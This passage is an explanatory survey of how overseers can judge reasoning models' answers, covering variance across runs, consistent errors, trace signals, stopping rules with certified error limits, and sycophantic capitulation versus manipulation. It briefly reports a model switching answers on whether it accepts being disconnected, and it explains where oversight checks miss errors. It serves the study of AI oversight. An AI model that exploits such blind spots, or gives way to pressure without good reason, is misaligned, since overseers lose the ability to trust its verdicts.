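For the scattered model this is 0.48/0.80, or 60%. When only two verdicts are possible, error-incoherence is also the chance that another run corrects a wrong verdict. Suppose a team's model is wrong on 20% of past reviews, and two runs disagree on 10% of all past reviews. Error-incoherence is 0.10/0.40, or 25%, so running the model again would correct one wrong verdict in four.

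Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all of which newer models have since surpassed. They collected at least 30 runs per question, which was enough for stable averages over a whole test but not necessarily for a single question. An overseer with three or four runs therefore has only a rough estimate.

They used three main kinds of task:

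- **Science questions** came from GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice test.
- **Coding tasks** came from SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes real software faults. The researchers recorded which of the project's tests each attempt passed.
- **Safety questions** asked, for example, whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers compared the answers with one labelled as safe.

On all three, error-incoherence was higher for questions where the models reasoned or acted longer. In one example, chosen because it was extreme, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every run. The safety evidence is weaker than the rest because the published multiple-choice results omit question sets that showed no noticeable trend.

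### Longer traces and larger budgets

Difficulty explains part of this pattern. Models reason for longer on harder questions, and accuracy fell as the average length rose. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at their median length, or at the median number of actions for coding. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half.

Accuracy was nearly the same in the two halves, so an unusually long run is not much more likely to be wrong than a short run on the same question, but its answer is harder to predict. For example, suppose the short runs always get one yes-or-no question right and another wrong, while the long runs are right half the time on each. Both groups are 50% accurate, but error-incoherence is 0% for the short runs and 50% for the long ones.

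Larger reasoning budgets set by the researchers had the opposite effect, improving accuracy and slightly reducing error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

These results are compatible because a budget applies to every run, while a run's natural length depends on what happens during it. A run may be long because the model got conflicting results or abandoned an approach, and either could also make its final answer less predictable. A larger budget gives every run more room to find and correct mistakes. Similarly, patients who stay in hospital longer than others with the same illness tend to be sicker, even if an extra day would help everyone.

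Hägele and colleagues also suspect that budgets help by improving error correction, but they didn't test this, and developers haven't published how their budgets work. An overseer who sees an unusually long trace therefore has a reason to run the question again, but not to lower the budget.

Averaging over runs reduces variance more reliably. With o4-mini, the researchers collected 320 answers to each science question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the scattered model above, averaging four runs would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and leave bias² at 0.32. An agent acting in the world can rarely average over runs, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

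### What agreement between runs is worth

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in their original form and in several variants, such as reordered options, paraphrases and translations. Answers that varied between versions were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 6% for consistent ones.

Yet 60% of all the errors were consistent, because about 90% of all the answers were. An overseer who double-checked only the inconsistent answers would check a tenth of the total and find 40% of the errors. Requiring stricter agreement hardly helps, since in 78% of the consistent errors the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. (The 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, so these percentages are less precise than the number suggests.)

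Consistent answers are more reliable on some tasks than on others. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a leading model's highly consistent answers to GPQA questions were wrong 48% of the time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on legal documents. When all twelve answers were identical, Claude Sonnet was right in 70 of 76 cases, and another system, JEV, in 67 of 84. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selecting genes from experimental data returned nearly the same list every time, but some lists shared no genes with the reference analysis.

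Making models larger doesn't remove repeated mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all make the same mistake. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew, inconsistent errors on short factual questions fell sharply, while self-consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that larger models' errors were less scattered on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be more scattered, though that trend was noisy. So as models improve, comparing runs may reveal a smaller share of the mistakes that remain on easy questions.

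A second model can catch some mistakes that another model keeps making. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this to build a better detector by training a probe on a second model's activations as it read the first model's answer. For one small model's self-consistent errors, the detector ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one about 88% of the time, up from about 83% without the second model.

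Newer models seem to share more of their mistakes. GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 finance items. Each model was consistently wrong on about 5% of items overall, so the shared items are probably more than half of each model's consistent errors. Some overlap is inevitable because some questions are hard for both models, and unlike Tan and colleagues' count, this one includes items where the two models gave different wrong answers. Still, a second model's agreement is less reassuring than you would expect from the 9.6% figure.

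Reasoning may make some mistakes easier to notice. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), researchers inserted a misleading passage into questions from a graduate economics exam. Models without a reasoning mode then repeated the same wrong answer more consistently. Models that reason by default became slightly less consistent, although their accuracy fell by about as much as the other models' did. Their consistency score fell by only 0.015, so an overseer would need many questions to detect the change.

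Agreement within one trace means something different from agreement between complete runs. Datta and colleagues found that the forced answer never changed on about half of their multiple-choice questions, so a trace without flips is common. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined 134 cases in which repeated forced answers agreed on something wrong. The model had settled on a wrong answer in only 25% of them. In 19%, the format of the forced question had produced the error. In the other 57%, the model had not yet reached an answer, so several identical forced answers may be the same placeholder repeated.

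### Do doubt and contradiction in the text predict errors?

An overseer who can read the trace might try to detect a wrong answer from the trace's wording. Wrong traces contain more expressions of doubt, but they are also longer, which could explain the difference. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) controlled for length using 960 traces from a model with 4 billion parameters, 32 for each of 30 competition problems. The study sorted the traces into five groups by length and compared right and wrong ones within each group.

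Phrases of doubt such as "wait" or "not sure" appeared about once every 200 words in both correct and wrong traces. Phrases that mark a contradiction, such as "which is impossible", were moderately more common in wrong traces. Explicit changes of approach were more than four times as common in wrong traces, but that figure is not adjusted for trace length.

The best signal of a wrong answer was recomputation. Lee and colleagues measured it by counting the numbers that each trace derived at least three times. In the group of shortest traces, wrong traces had 14.6 such numbers per 100 words and right traces had 4.9. In the next group, the rates were 9.9 and 5.2. In every group except the longest, wrong traces had 1.5 to 3 times the rate of right ones.

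This comparison controls for length but not for differences between problems. Most wrong traces probably come from the harder problems, which may require more arithmetic. A model that tries one value after another will also repeat many numbers, so the count may partly reflect trial and error. A team could test this by comparing right and wrong traces of the same problem.

A contradiction can be a good sign if the model finds its cause. In one of the paper's examples, a model working on a geometry problem found that its distances were impossible, traced the error to a misreading of how two circles touched, and reached the right answer. Another version of the model tried eight sets of values without rechecking how the circles touched, and ran out of space. Lee and colleagues had trained the successful version to move towards right intermediate answers and away from wrong ones. It wrote more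 contradictions on average than a version without this training, and the researchers describe the extra contradictions as mostly productive. That interpretation is uncertain, because contradictions and accuracy rose together on only two of the four tests.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* looked at larger changes, in which a model drops one strategy for another. For a small model on three tasks, traces with such a change were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. Combining the tasks exaggerates the difference, because more than 80% of the changes occurred in sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14% with a change and 33% without. Comparing traces of the same problem reduced this gap from 18 points to 8, so more than half of it arose because changes were more common on harder problems. In crosswords, traces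 with a change were right more often, but the difference was no longer clear when the researchers compared traces of the same clue.

The same paper shows why an overseer shouldn't ask a model to reconsider every time. The cue to reconsider, which helped on mathematics, corrected 23% of the wrong answers but made 23% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, it would lower the accuracy of any model that started above about 50%.

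### Confidence during the trace

The model's own probabilities are another possible signal. *The Cost of Reasoning* found that confidence tends to rise during a trace whether the answer is right or wrong, so a rise is little help in judging the answer. The shape of the rise may be more useful. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that in mathematics and logic, the pattern of uncertainty over a whole trace strongly predicts whether the answer is right. On average, uncertainty falls in both right and wrong traces, but the curves for the two groups differ in places.

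A link between unstable answers and errors could still mostly reflect length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that, in the traces it studied, much of what confidence filters detect is the effect of length. Before adopting a complicated confidence measure, an overseer should check that it predicts errors better than a word count does.

Training can make changes in confidence more informative. *CALIBER* (2026) describes models trained to give accurate probabilities both before and after reasoning. After training, their confidence rose more during reasoning when the final answer was right than when it was wrong. An overseer can't assume the same of a model without this training.

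### People who change their minds

Most students believe that changing an exam answer will lower their score. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues tested this belief on the midterm exams of 1,561 psychology students, in research first published as *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005). Of 3,291 changes, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another. None of the 33 studies they reviewed found that changing answers made students worse off. They attribute the belief to regret, because changing a right answer is more frustrating and more memorable than failing to correct a wrong one.

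These figures help explain how instability can be a warning even when revision helps. Only 25% of the answers the students changed had been right at first, and 51% were right afterwards. The new answers were still wrong about half the time, probably more often than the answers the students left alone. An overseer with many reviews and little time should therefore double-check the ones whose verdict changed, but shouldn't assume that the earlier verdict was better. The students also chose which answers to change, so their success doesn't show that reconsidering every answer would help.

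Forecasters who revise often tend to be more accurate. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzed forecasts by 515 people on 481 geopolitical questions in a four-year tournament. It measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half. People who updated often and in small steps scored about half a standard deviation better than average, and people who updated rarely and in large steps scored worse than average by about the same amount.

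Forecasters who revised in small steps differed mainly in making better first forecasts, which left them less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than others but improved more over time. People who often re-entered the same forecast were slightly less accurate, after adjusting for how often they updated. This does not support the view that repeating an answer makes it more trustworthy.

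Smaller steps alone would not have made the weaker forecasters accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every update 20% to 30% larger, the final scores improved by only 0.3% on average. The researchers report in Scientific American that an hour of randomly assigned training led people to update more often, in smaller steps and with better results. But the training also taught them to use base rates and combine sources, which could have improved their accuracy directly.

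Forecasters can read the news between updates, but a model that rereads the same code gets no new evidence. Frequent revision is therefore a better sign in a code reviewer that runs tests as it works than in one that only rereads. The team also can't tell from the three verdicts in the code review how much the model's confidence changed each time. The verdict goes from "safe" to "unsafe" whether the model's probability that the code is safe falls from 52% to 48% or from 95% to 5%, so the team should ask for a probability with every verdict.

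## When should the reasoning be stopped?

Further reasoning takes time and money, so an overseer has to judge whether it is worthwhile. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1987) divides the value of a computation into the benefit its result adds to a decision and the losses from computing it. For a doctor using a diagnostic program, the result might lead to a better choice of treatment, while the losses include any harm to the patient during the wait. When delay does enough harm, a rough answer now can be worth more than an exact one later.

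Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a stopping condition in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation. It is how much the reasoner can expect its decision to improve if it does the computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing. When no computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop and act.

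### Thought that cannot change the decision

Suppose that releasing a safe change to the login code is worth 1 unit to the team, releasing an unsafe one costs 9, and holding the change back is worth nothing. If the chance that the change is safe is *p*, a release is worth

*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9

on average, so the team should release only above 90%.

A stretch of thought that will move the estimate from 60% to either 80% or 40% is worthless by itself, because the team holds the change back in both cases. A stretch that is equally likely to move the estimate from 88% to 92% or 84% has some value, although it moves the estimate by only 4 points. The team releases the change at 92%, gaining 0.2 on average, and gains nothing at 84%, so the stretch is worth 0.1, not counting the time and compute it uses.

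Looking only one stretch ahead can be a mistake, though. Suppose that from 80%, another stretch would lead to 95% or 65%. A team at 60% then has a one-in-four chance of reaching 95% in two stretches, and a release at 95% is worth 0.5. The two stretches together are therefore worth 0.125, although the first is worth nothing alone. The team would run the second only if the first raised the estimate to 80%, so it would need 1.5 stretches on average. The plan is worthwhile if each stretch costs less than about 0.08.

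*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, so practical programs often look only one step ahead. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the principle to language models, and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to agents, whose tools can gather information and change something in the world at the same time.

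A stopping rule sets in advance when to end the reasoning and take the current answer. Most stopping rules for reasoning models try to predict whether the answer will change or whether it is right, without accounting for the decision that depends on it. An overseer can still consider that decision by hand. Before requesting more reasoning, the team should be able to name a result that would change what it does next.

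### A fixed budget

The simplest rule gives every question the same number of tokens. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example that is useful for comparing rules. The ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. The model, Qwen3-32B, reasoned for 1,060 tokens. Forced answers along the way were:

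| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The right answer is 109. A budget of 512 tokens gets it at half the cost, while a budget of 256 returns 112.

A small reasoning budget can seem sufficient if the model continues its working outside that budget. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) limited a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 to 256 reasoning tokens. It kept at least 95% of its usual accuracy on school and competition mathematics. But they limited only the trace, so the model could keep working in the visible answer. Dong and colleagues cut the same model's traces on the same set of competition problems and asked for an answer immediately. When they allowed cutting to spoil at most 5% of the answers, a fixed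 budget saved only 23% of the tokens.

### Waiting for the answer to repeat

On the stability view, an answer can be trusted once it stops changing, so the reasoning can be stopped at that point. On the question about Allen's age, a rule that stops when two successive answers agree would end the reasoning at 128 tokens with 99, Allen's present age. A rule that requires three identical answers would return 109, but only at 1,024 tokens, when the model had just 36 left to write.

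*Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes software that makes a model answer at regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens, and calculates the share of its last few answers that match the newest one. The software stops the reasoning when that share is high enough, ignoring any answer that contains a hesitation such as "wait" or "hmm". The paper reports saving up to half of the computation across several kinds of reasoning system, with no loss of accuracy.

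Liu and Wang had much worse results on hard questions with their sentence-by-sentence rule. For a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, it helped on general knowledge and was ruinous on competition mathematics:

| Test | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, stopped on repeats | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 35.0% | 38.4% | 37% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18% |
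| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.0% | 55.0% | 75% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82% |

The rule probably stopped too early on the harder problems, where a model can repeat a placeholder answer several times before it has worked anything out. Requiring a longer run of identical answers would help with placeholders. Liu and Wang also report that on MATH-500-style problems, answers typically stop changing after about 60% of the reasoning steps. But they needed the whole trace to find that point, because someone watching the model work can't tell whether its latest change of answer will be its last.

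A longer run of identical answers doesn't help when the model is consistently wrong. Take the two imaginary code reviewers from the last section, both right 60% of the time. If the scattered model's attempts are independent, five identical verdicts in a row are right 88% of the time, and ten are right 98% of the time. The repeating model gives ten identical verdicts on every change, so a run of ten is still right only 60% of the time. Real forced answers fall somewhere in between, because they come from one trace and share its mistakes.

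Fu and colleagues note that answers settle whether or not they are correct. Their mathematical analysis concerns whether a long run of identical answers predicts the model's final answer, which may be wrong. They also found that a higher stability score tended to mean fewer steps remained before the right answer, with an average correlation of 0.52, but they included only questions the model could solve.

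If the model would have ended up wrong anyway, stopping it early saves money and loses nothing. So stopping the model when it repeats an answer can be a sensible way to cut costs, even if the repetition gives the overseer no reason to believe the answer.

### Waiting for confidence

Other rules end the reasoning once the model's confidence in its current answer passes a threshold. Software forces an answer at each pause and calculates confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared several such signals and found that the threshold needed for a given error rate differed widely between them. Stopping at "90% confidence" therefore doesn't mean that 10% of the answers will be wrong, and the overseer has to test the rule to find its actual error rate.

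A confidence rule also won't stop the model early on a question it can't solve, because the model never becomes confident enough. It runs until it reaches its token limit.

### Giving up

Wang and colleagues added a second threshold for questions the model can't solve. It starts low and rises as the model uses up its budget, and the software ends the reasoning if the model's confidence doesn't keep up. They tested this on mixtures of questions that Qwen3-8B could and couldn't solve with its full budget. The second threshold saved many tokens at similar accuracy when at least half the questions were unsolvable, but added little when three-quarters were solvable. The researchers counted these stops as wrong answers, and an overseer should treat them as "no answer".

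Some traces seem never to end. In experiments by Oladri and colleagues, the small R1 model attempted 200 past AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. It finished 56.5% of its traces, and 96.5% of those had the right answer. The other 43.5% reached the limit, and only 11.5% of those were right. On 30 newer problems, all 11 finished traces were correct and all 19 unfinished ones were incorrect.

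Part of the gap arises because a trace that stops before reaching an answer usually counts as wrong. Many of the unfinished traces may also have needed more tokens. When Liu and Wang ran the same model on AIME 2024, its traces averaged 10,768 tokens, which is longer than the limit Oladri and colleagues set. Oladri and colleagues also had the model always choose the most likely next token, whereas DeepSeek recommends some randomness to prevent endless repetition. Their result still shows that an unfinished trace is a strong reason to distrust any answer extracted from it.

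The researchers found no good way to spot these traces early. A probe of the model's activations at token 150 distinguished traces that would finish from those that wouldn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even that figure is inflated, because it comes from the best of 28 layers and the researchers counted any score below 50% as if it were the same distance above.

Unanswerable questions are easier to detect. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems with a necessary fact removed. Without help, the models declined fewer than 10% of these problems. The researchers collected 102 phrases that models tend to write when information is missing, such as "impossible to determine", and had software count them every 250 tokens. If the phrases appear too often, the software ends the reasoning, and the model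 can ask for the missing fact.

Each rule's threshold was set on answerable school mathematics problems, with the aim of interrupting at most 5% of answerable questions. Here are the averages over 12 models for similar problems and for a different set, the mathematics questions in MMLU, a general exam.

| Rule | Similar: answerable stopped | Similar: unanswerable stopped | MMLU: answerable stopped | MMLU: unanswerable stopped |
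|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace is too long | 4.5% | 32% | 12.9% | 40% |
| Confidence signal | 5.1% | 37% | 20.2% | 53% |
| Missing-information phrases | 5.4% | 71% | 2.6% | 75% |

For the login review, a trace full of such phrases might mean that nobody has told the model how the gateway treats expired tokens, which it can't learn by thinking longer. Xie and colleagues say the method suits commercial models because it needs only text, but that text is the trace, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't release in raw form.

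### Choosing a threshold with risk control

Each of these rules has a number to set, such as a token limit, a run length or a confidence threshold. Risk control means using test questions to choose that number so that a chosen error rate stays below a stated limit. For example, an overseer might want early stopping to cause a wrong answer on at most 5% of questions.

1. Run the model to the end on 500 past questions with known answers, and record its forced answer and confidence at regular points.
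2. Define a bad stop. Here it is a question that the model would have answered correctly if it had finished, but answers wrongly because the rule stopped it.
3. List the candidate thresholds in order, from the most cautious to the boldest, before looking at any results.
4. For each threshold in turn, count the bad stops. Then calculate how likely so few would be if the true rate were 5%.
5. Accept the threshold if that probability is at most 5%. At the first threshold that fails, end the search and use the last one that passed.

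If the true rate were 5%, the overseer would expect 25 bad stops in 500 questions. The probability of 12 or fewer is

P(Binomial(500, 0.05) ≤ 12) ≈ 0.003

so 12 bad stops are good evidence that the true rate is lower. A full search might look like this:

| Confidence needed to stop | Bad stops in 500 | Chance of so few at a true rate of 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | under 0.01% | Pass |
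| 97% | 7 | under 0.01% | Pass |
| 95% | 12 | 0.3% | Pass |
| 93% | 16 | 3.4% | Pass |
| 90% | 21 | 24% | Fail |

The overseer should use the 93% threshold. Promising an error rate of at most 5% requires an observed rate of 3.2% or less, which allows at most 16 bad stops. Someone who left out this safety margin might accept 21 bad stops (4.2%) or even 25 (5%). Wang and colleagues tried choosing thresholds without the margin on 40 random splits of their data. The error rate on new questions often exceeded the limit, but it stayed below the limit when they chose thresholds with a margin.

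The order matters because a threshold that breaks the limit can pass its test by luck. This could easily happen if the overseer tried a hundred thresholds in any order and kept whichever looked best. In the ordered search, such a threshold can be chosen only if the first one on the list that breaks the limit passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Small samples can't support strict limits. Even with no bad stops, a 5% limit needs at least 59 questions, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and a 1% limit needs at least 299. The software team could collect 200 past code changes, which is enough to establish a 5% limit if there are at most 4 bad stops, but too few to establish a 1% limit.

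### What counts as a bad stop

Researchers define the error in different ways, so a 5% limit can mean different things in different papers. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, mainly tested whether the early answer matches the model's answer at the end of its budget. This test requires no answer key and makes sense for questions that the model can never solve. They trained probes to predict the match and calibrated the stopping threshold by a method like the one above. On questions similar to the training questions, the rule cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% without hurting performance. On new sets of questions, it saved at most 20%, and in the worst case it did no better than a fixed budget.

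Under that definition, stopping on a wrong answer is a success if the model would have finished with the same wrong answer. Dong and colleagues likewise don't count an error against the stopping rule if full reasoning would also have got the question wrong. Their 5% limit applies only to the accuracy lost by stopping early, so if the full model is wrong on 30% of questions, the stopped model could be wrong on up to 35%. Wang and colleagues are stricter about confident stops, and count one as an error whenever the answer is wrong, whatever the model might have said later.

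### Does a learned rule beat a fixed budget?

Papers on stopping rules usually report how many tokens they save compared with letting the model finish. Dong and colleagues asked whether a plain token budget, certified to the same limit, would save as much. Their learned rule combined eight features, including the current budget, the model's confidence, how long the answer had held, and how often words such as "wait" appeared. They compared the two on 15 combinations of model and test. These are the savings for Qwen3-32B under a 5% limit:

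| Test | Fixed budget | Repeated answers | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.6% | 23.8% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500 | 18.3% | 13.7% | 28.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 33.4% | 26.8% | 19.2% |
| GPQA (hard science) | 4.7% | 8.8% | 19.2% |

Averaged over all 15 combinations, the fixed budget saved 20.5% and the learned rule saved 22.7%. The rule based on repeated answers saved less than the fixed budget in 14 of the 15. A signal that sometimes gives high confidence to a wrong answer can meet a 5% limit only with a very strict threshold, which stops few traces early.

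The learned rule did best where questions needed very different amounts of reasoning. On GPQA, one in ten of the questions that the models could answer took more than about 5,800 tokens to settle. A single token budget must be large enough for those questions, while the learned rule can stop the reasoning sooner on the others.

The fixed budget did best on MMLU-Pro because the models would have got 18% to 41% of those questions wrong anyway. Cutting a trace that would have ended in a wrong answer can't cause a bad stop, and the budget cuts every such trace that is long enough. Much of the saving came from ending these failed attempts sooner.

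The better rule also changed with the limit, switching at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations as Dong and colleagues raised it from 5% to 20%. Checking can also be expensive, because each forced answer may require sending the whole trace to the model again. At typical prices for a commercial service that charges in full for resending the trace, checking at 14 points saved nothing in their worked examples, and a fixed budget was usually the better choice. A probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B also showed no consistent advantage over the fixed budget.

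An overseer could start with a certified budget, which needs no training data, and test a learned rule against it on the same questions. Choosing between the two this way saved 23.7% on average, but led to a bad choice on one test that had only 99 calibration questions.

### What a 5% limit leaves out

Dong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both limit the rate of bad stops across all questions, including those on which the model finished normally. Suppose a rule stops 20% of traces early and causes bad stops on 5% of all questions. The rule meets a 5% limit, but one in four of its early answers comes from a bad stop. An overseer who receives an early answer needs to know the error rate among early answers.

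The limit also applies to the average across all kinds of question. If 90% of a team's reviews are routine, with a bad-stop rate of 2%, and 10% concern security, with a rate of 30%, the overall rate is 4.8%. The team would be within its limit but still have poor grounds for trusting an early verdict on the login code. It could calibrate on security reviews alone, if it has enough of them.

Some methods can also miss the error limit because of an unlucky draw of test questions. The search above gives 95% confidence that the chosen threshold meets the limit, but weaker methods guarantee only that the error rate meets it on average across all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) calculates the risk for a related method, which returns a set of possible answers instead of one. With 500 calibration examples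 and a 10% limit, there is a 48% chance that the overseer's own set of examples leads to an error rate above 10%.

All these calculations assume that future questions resemble the test questions. Dong and colleagues deliberately broke that assumption by calibrating rules on one set of questions and using them on another. The fixed budget and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 such pairs. In the worst cases, they caused bad stops on 51% and 45% of the questions, respectively. For Qwen3-8B, both rules had bad stops on about 22% of competition problems after being calibrated on school mathematics.

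Most failures occurred when the new questions needed longer traces than the old ones. When the new questions needed shorter traces, the rules were usually safe but allowed more reasoning than necessary. Recalibrating on the new questions brought the average rate below 5% in every pair. Wang and colleagues' thresholds, by contrast, stayed within the limit when moved between mathematics and science questions. This may be because they calibrated on few questions, which requires a large safety margin.

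A stopping rule can also adapt during a trace. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe that scores each step, then updates itself as if the answer were not ready yet. A later step therefore has to stand out from the earlier ones to score highly. On new competition problems, this rule saved 67% of the computation, compared with 25% for a fixed probe, and its measured error rate stayed low. The formal guarantee still requires new questions to resemble the calibration ones, so only experiments support the result on these problems.

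Once a stopping rule is in use, its mistakes are hard to see because it prevents the model from giving the later answer needed to judge whether a stop was bad. Dong and colleagues recommend letting the model finish on a sample of questions with known answers and comparing the results.

### Why the rule has to come first

Suppose a reasoner says "yes" or "no" at random, and someone who wants a "yes" may check up to five times and stop whenever they like. They will get one with probability

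1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

even though the reasoner knows nothing. A less extreme case is more realistic. Imagine that the login change is unsafe and the model says so 80% of the time, independently at each check. A manager who is keen to release can check five times and stop at the first "safe", and will succeed 67% of the time. The record would show a review that ended in approval.

The ideal stop in earlier experiments was accurate for the same reason, except that the moment was chosen using an answer key instead of a preference. Writing down the stopping rule beforehand removes that choice. If the team decides in advance to take the verdict at minute 30, the same model approves the unsafe change 20% of the time.

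Probabilities from a sound reasoner don't have this weakness. Suppose its estimate that the change is safe starts at 60%, and the manager waits for it to reach 90%. Because of the martingale property, the average estimate when the manager stops is still 60%, whatever stopping rule they use. The estimate can therefore reach 90% at most two-thirds of the time (0.6/0.9), and when it does, the change is safe 90% of the time. Someone who waits for a bare "safe" doesn't have these guarantees, and neither does someone using probabilities from a model whose estimates drift predictably.

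Software that checks a trace repeatedly can make the same mistake as the manager. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks is 64%. To solve this, Xie and colleagues take the trace for each answerable test question and find the highest frequency of missing-information phrases at any check. With 99 questions and a 5% limit on false alarms, they set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these peaks. If a new answerable question resembles the test questions, its trace has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding the threshold, no matter how many times it is checked.

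### Guarantees that survive repeated looking

An anytime-valid guarantee holds at every moment simultaneously, so people can check the results and stop whenever they like. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) developed one for organisations that release some of a model's answers and withhold the rest. Their example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of the answers it releases to fail an automatic check of dosages, drug conflicts and cited guidelines. The hospital can't wait for a quarterly average, because an early cluster of failures would already break the contract.

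Their method works like a bet against the claim that a confidence threshold is unsafe. Suppose the hospital starts with an imaginary $1 and stakes half a unit for each dollar it holds on every answer that the threshold would release. If the answer passes the check, the money grows by 2.5%. If it fails, the money shrinks by 47.5%. At a failure rate of exactly 5%, the average change is

0.95 × 2.5% − 0.05 × 47.5% = 0

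and at higher failure rates the hospital loses money on average. If the threshold is unsafe, the chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most one in 20, by the same reasoning that limits how often a 60% estimate can reach 90%. Once the money reaches $20, the hospital can accept the threshold with 95% confidence, and it may check the balance after every answer.

Reaching $20 takes 122 passes in a row, and each failure cancels the hospital's gains from about 26 passes. The largest possible bet would reach $20 after 59 passes, the same minimum as before, but a single failure would lose everything. Khosravi and Huo adjust the size of the bet as results come in. They also test 15 thresholds at once, which raises the target to about $490.

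This fixes two of the gaps in an ordinary 5% limit. The guarantee covers only released answers, so withholding many answers can't hide a high failure rate among the rest. It also holds at every point in the hospital's own run of answers, while developers keep updating the model. In tests in medicine, law, finance and science, this method was the only one of ten that kept its guarantee in every setting without withholding every answer.

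The theorem does, however, add a margin to the 5% limit. The margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of released answers, so the hospital must release four times as many answers to halve it. It is largest at the start, when the contract is easiest to break. The theorem also assumes that less confident answers fail at least as often as more confident ones, and that the model's reliability doesn't change too quickly.

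The method matters mainly when the hospital gets the result of the check after it has released the answer. If it can run the check beforehand, it can hold back every answer that fails.

Hultberg and colleagues study overseers who recalibrate whenever new test questions arrive. An ordinary guarantee covers one calibration set of a fixed size. They prove that, under mild conditions, an overseer who keeps recalibrating with such a guarantee will exceed the limit infinitely often. They propose a larger safety margin that covers every size at once and shrinks as data accumulates. This method requires new questions to come from the same source as the old ones, or to differ in a way the overseer can describe exactly.

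Neither method guarantees anything about a particular answer, and neither can detect a mistake that the check misses. If the software team used its tests as the check, an answer whose only flaw is one that no test covers would pass every time. The guarantee would also fail if someone reran the login review privately until it came out "safe" and recorded only that run, because the calculation includes only recorded results.

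## Does a changed answer show that the model has been manipulated?

Suppose the developer who wrote the login change reads the "unsafe" verdict at minute 10 and writes to the model, and the verdict at minute 30 is "safe". The developer may have pointed out a check that the model had missed, may have written only "Are you sure?", or may have known about the flaw and wanted the model to overlook it. The team sees the same change of verdict in every case.

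### Correction, capitulation and manipulation

A correction replaces a wrong answer with a right one for a good reason, while capitulation is a change made without a good reason, even if the new answer is right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a revision by the support the model had at the time rather than by whether the new answer is right, because credible evidence can point to the wrong answer and an unsupported claim can be true.

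Whether a model has been manipulated depends on what the other person did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Most of the accounts it covers treat manipulation as trickery, pressure or a way of bypassing reason, but philosophers have not agreed on a definition. For the code review, manipulation roughly means deliberately steering the model's verdict with something other than honest reasons.

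Capitulation and manipulation can each occur without the other. If an author honestly doubts the verdict and asks "Are you sure?", the model may capitulate even though the author hasn't manipulated it. If the model changes its answer because an author sent a forged test log, it has been manipulated but hasn't capitulated, because a test log is normally a good reason to change an answer.

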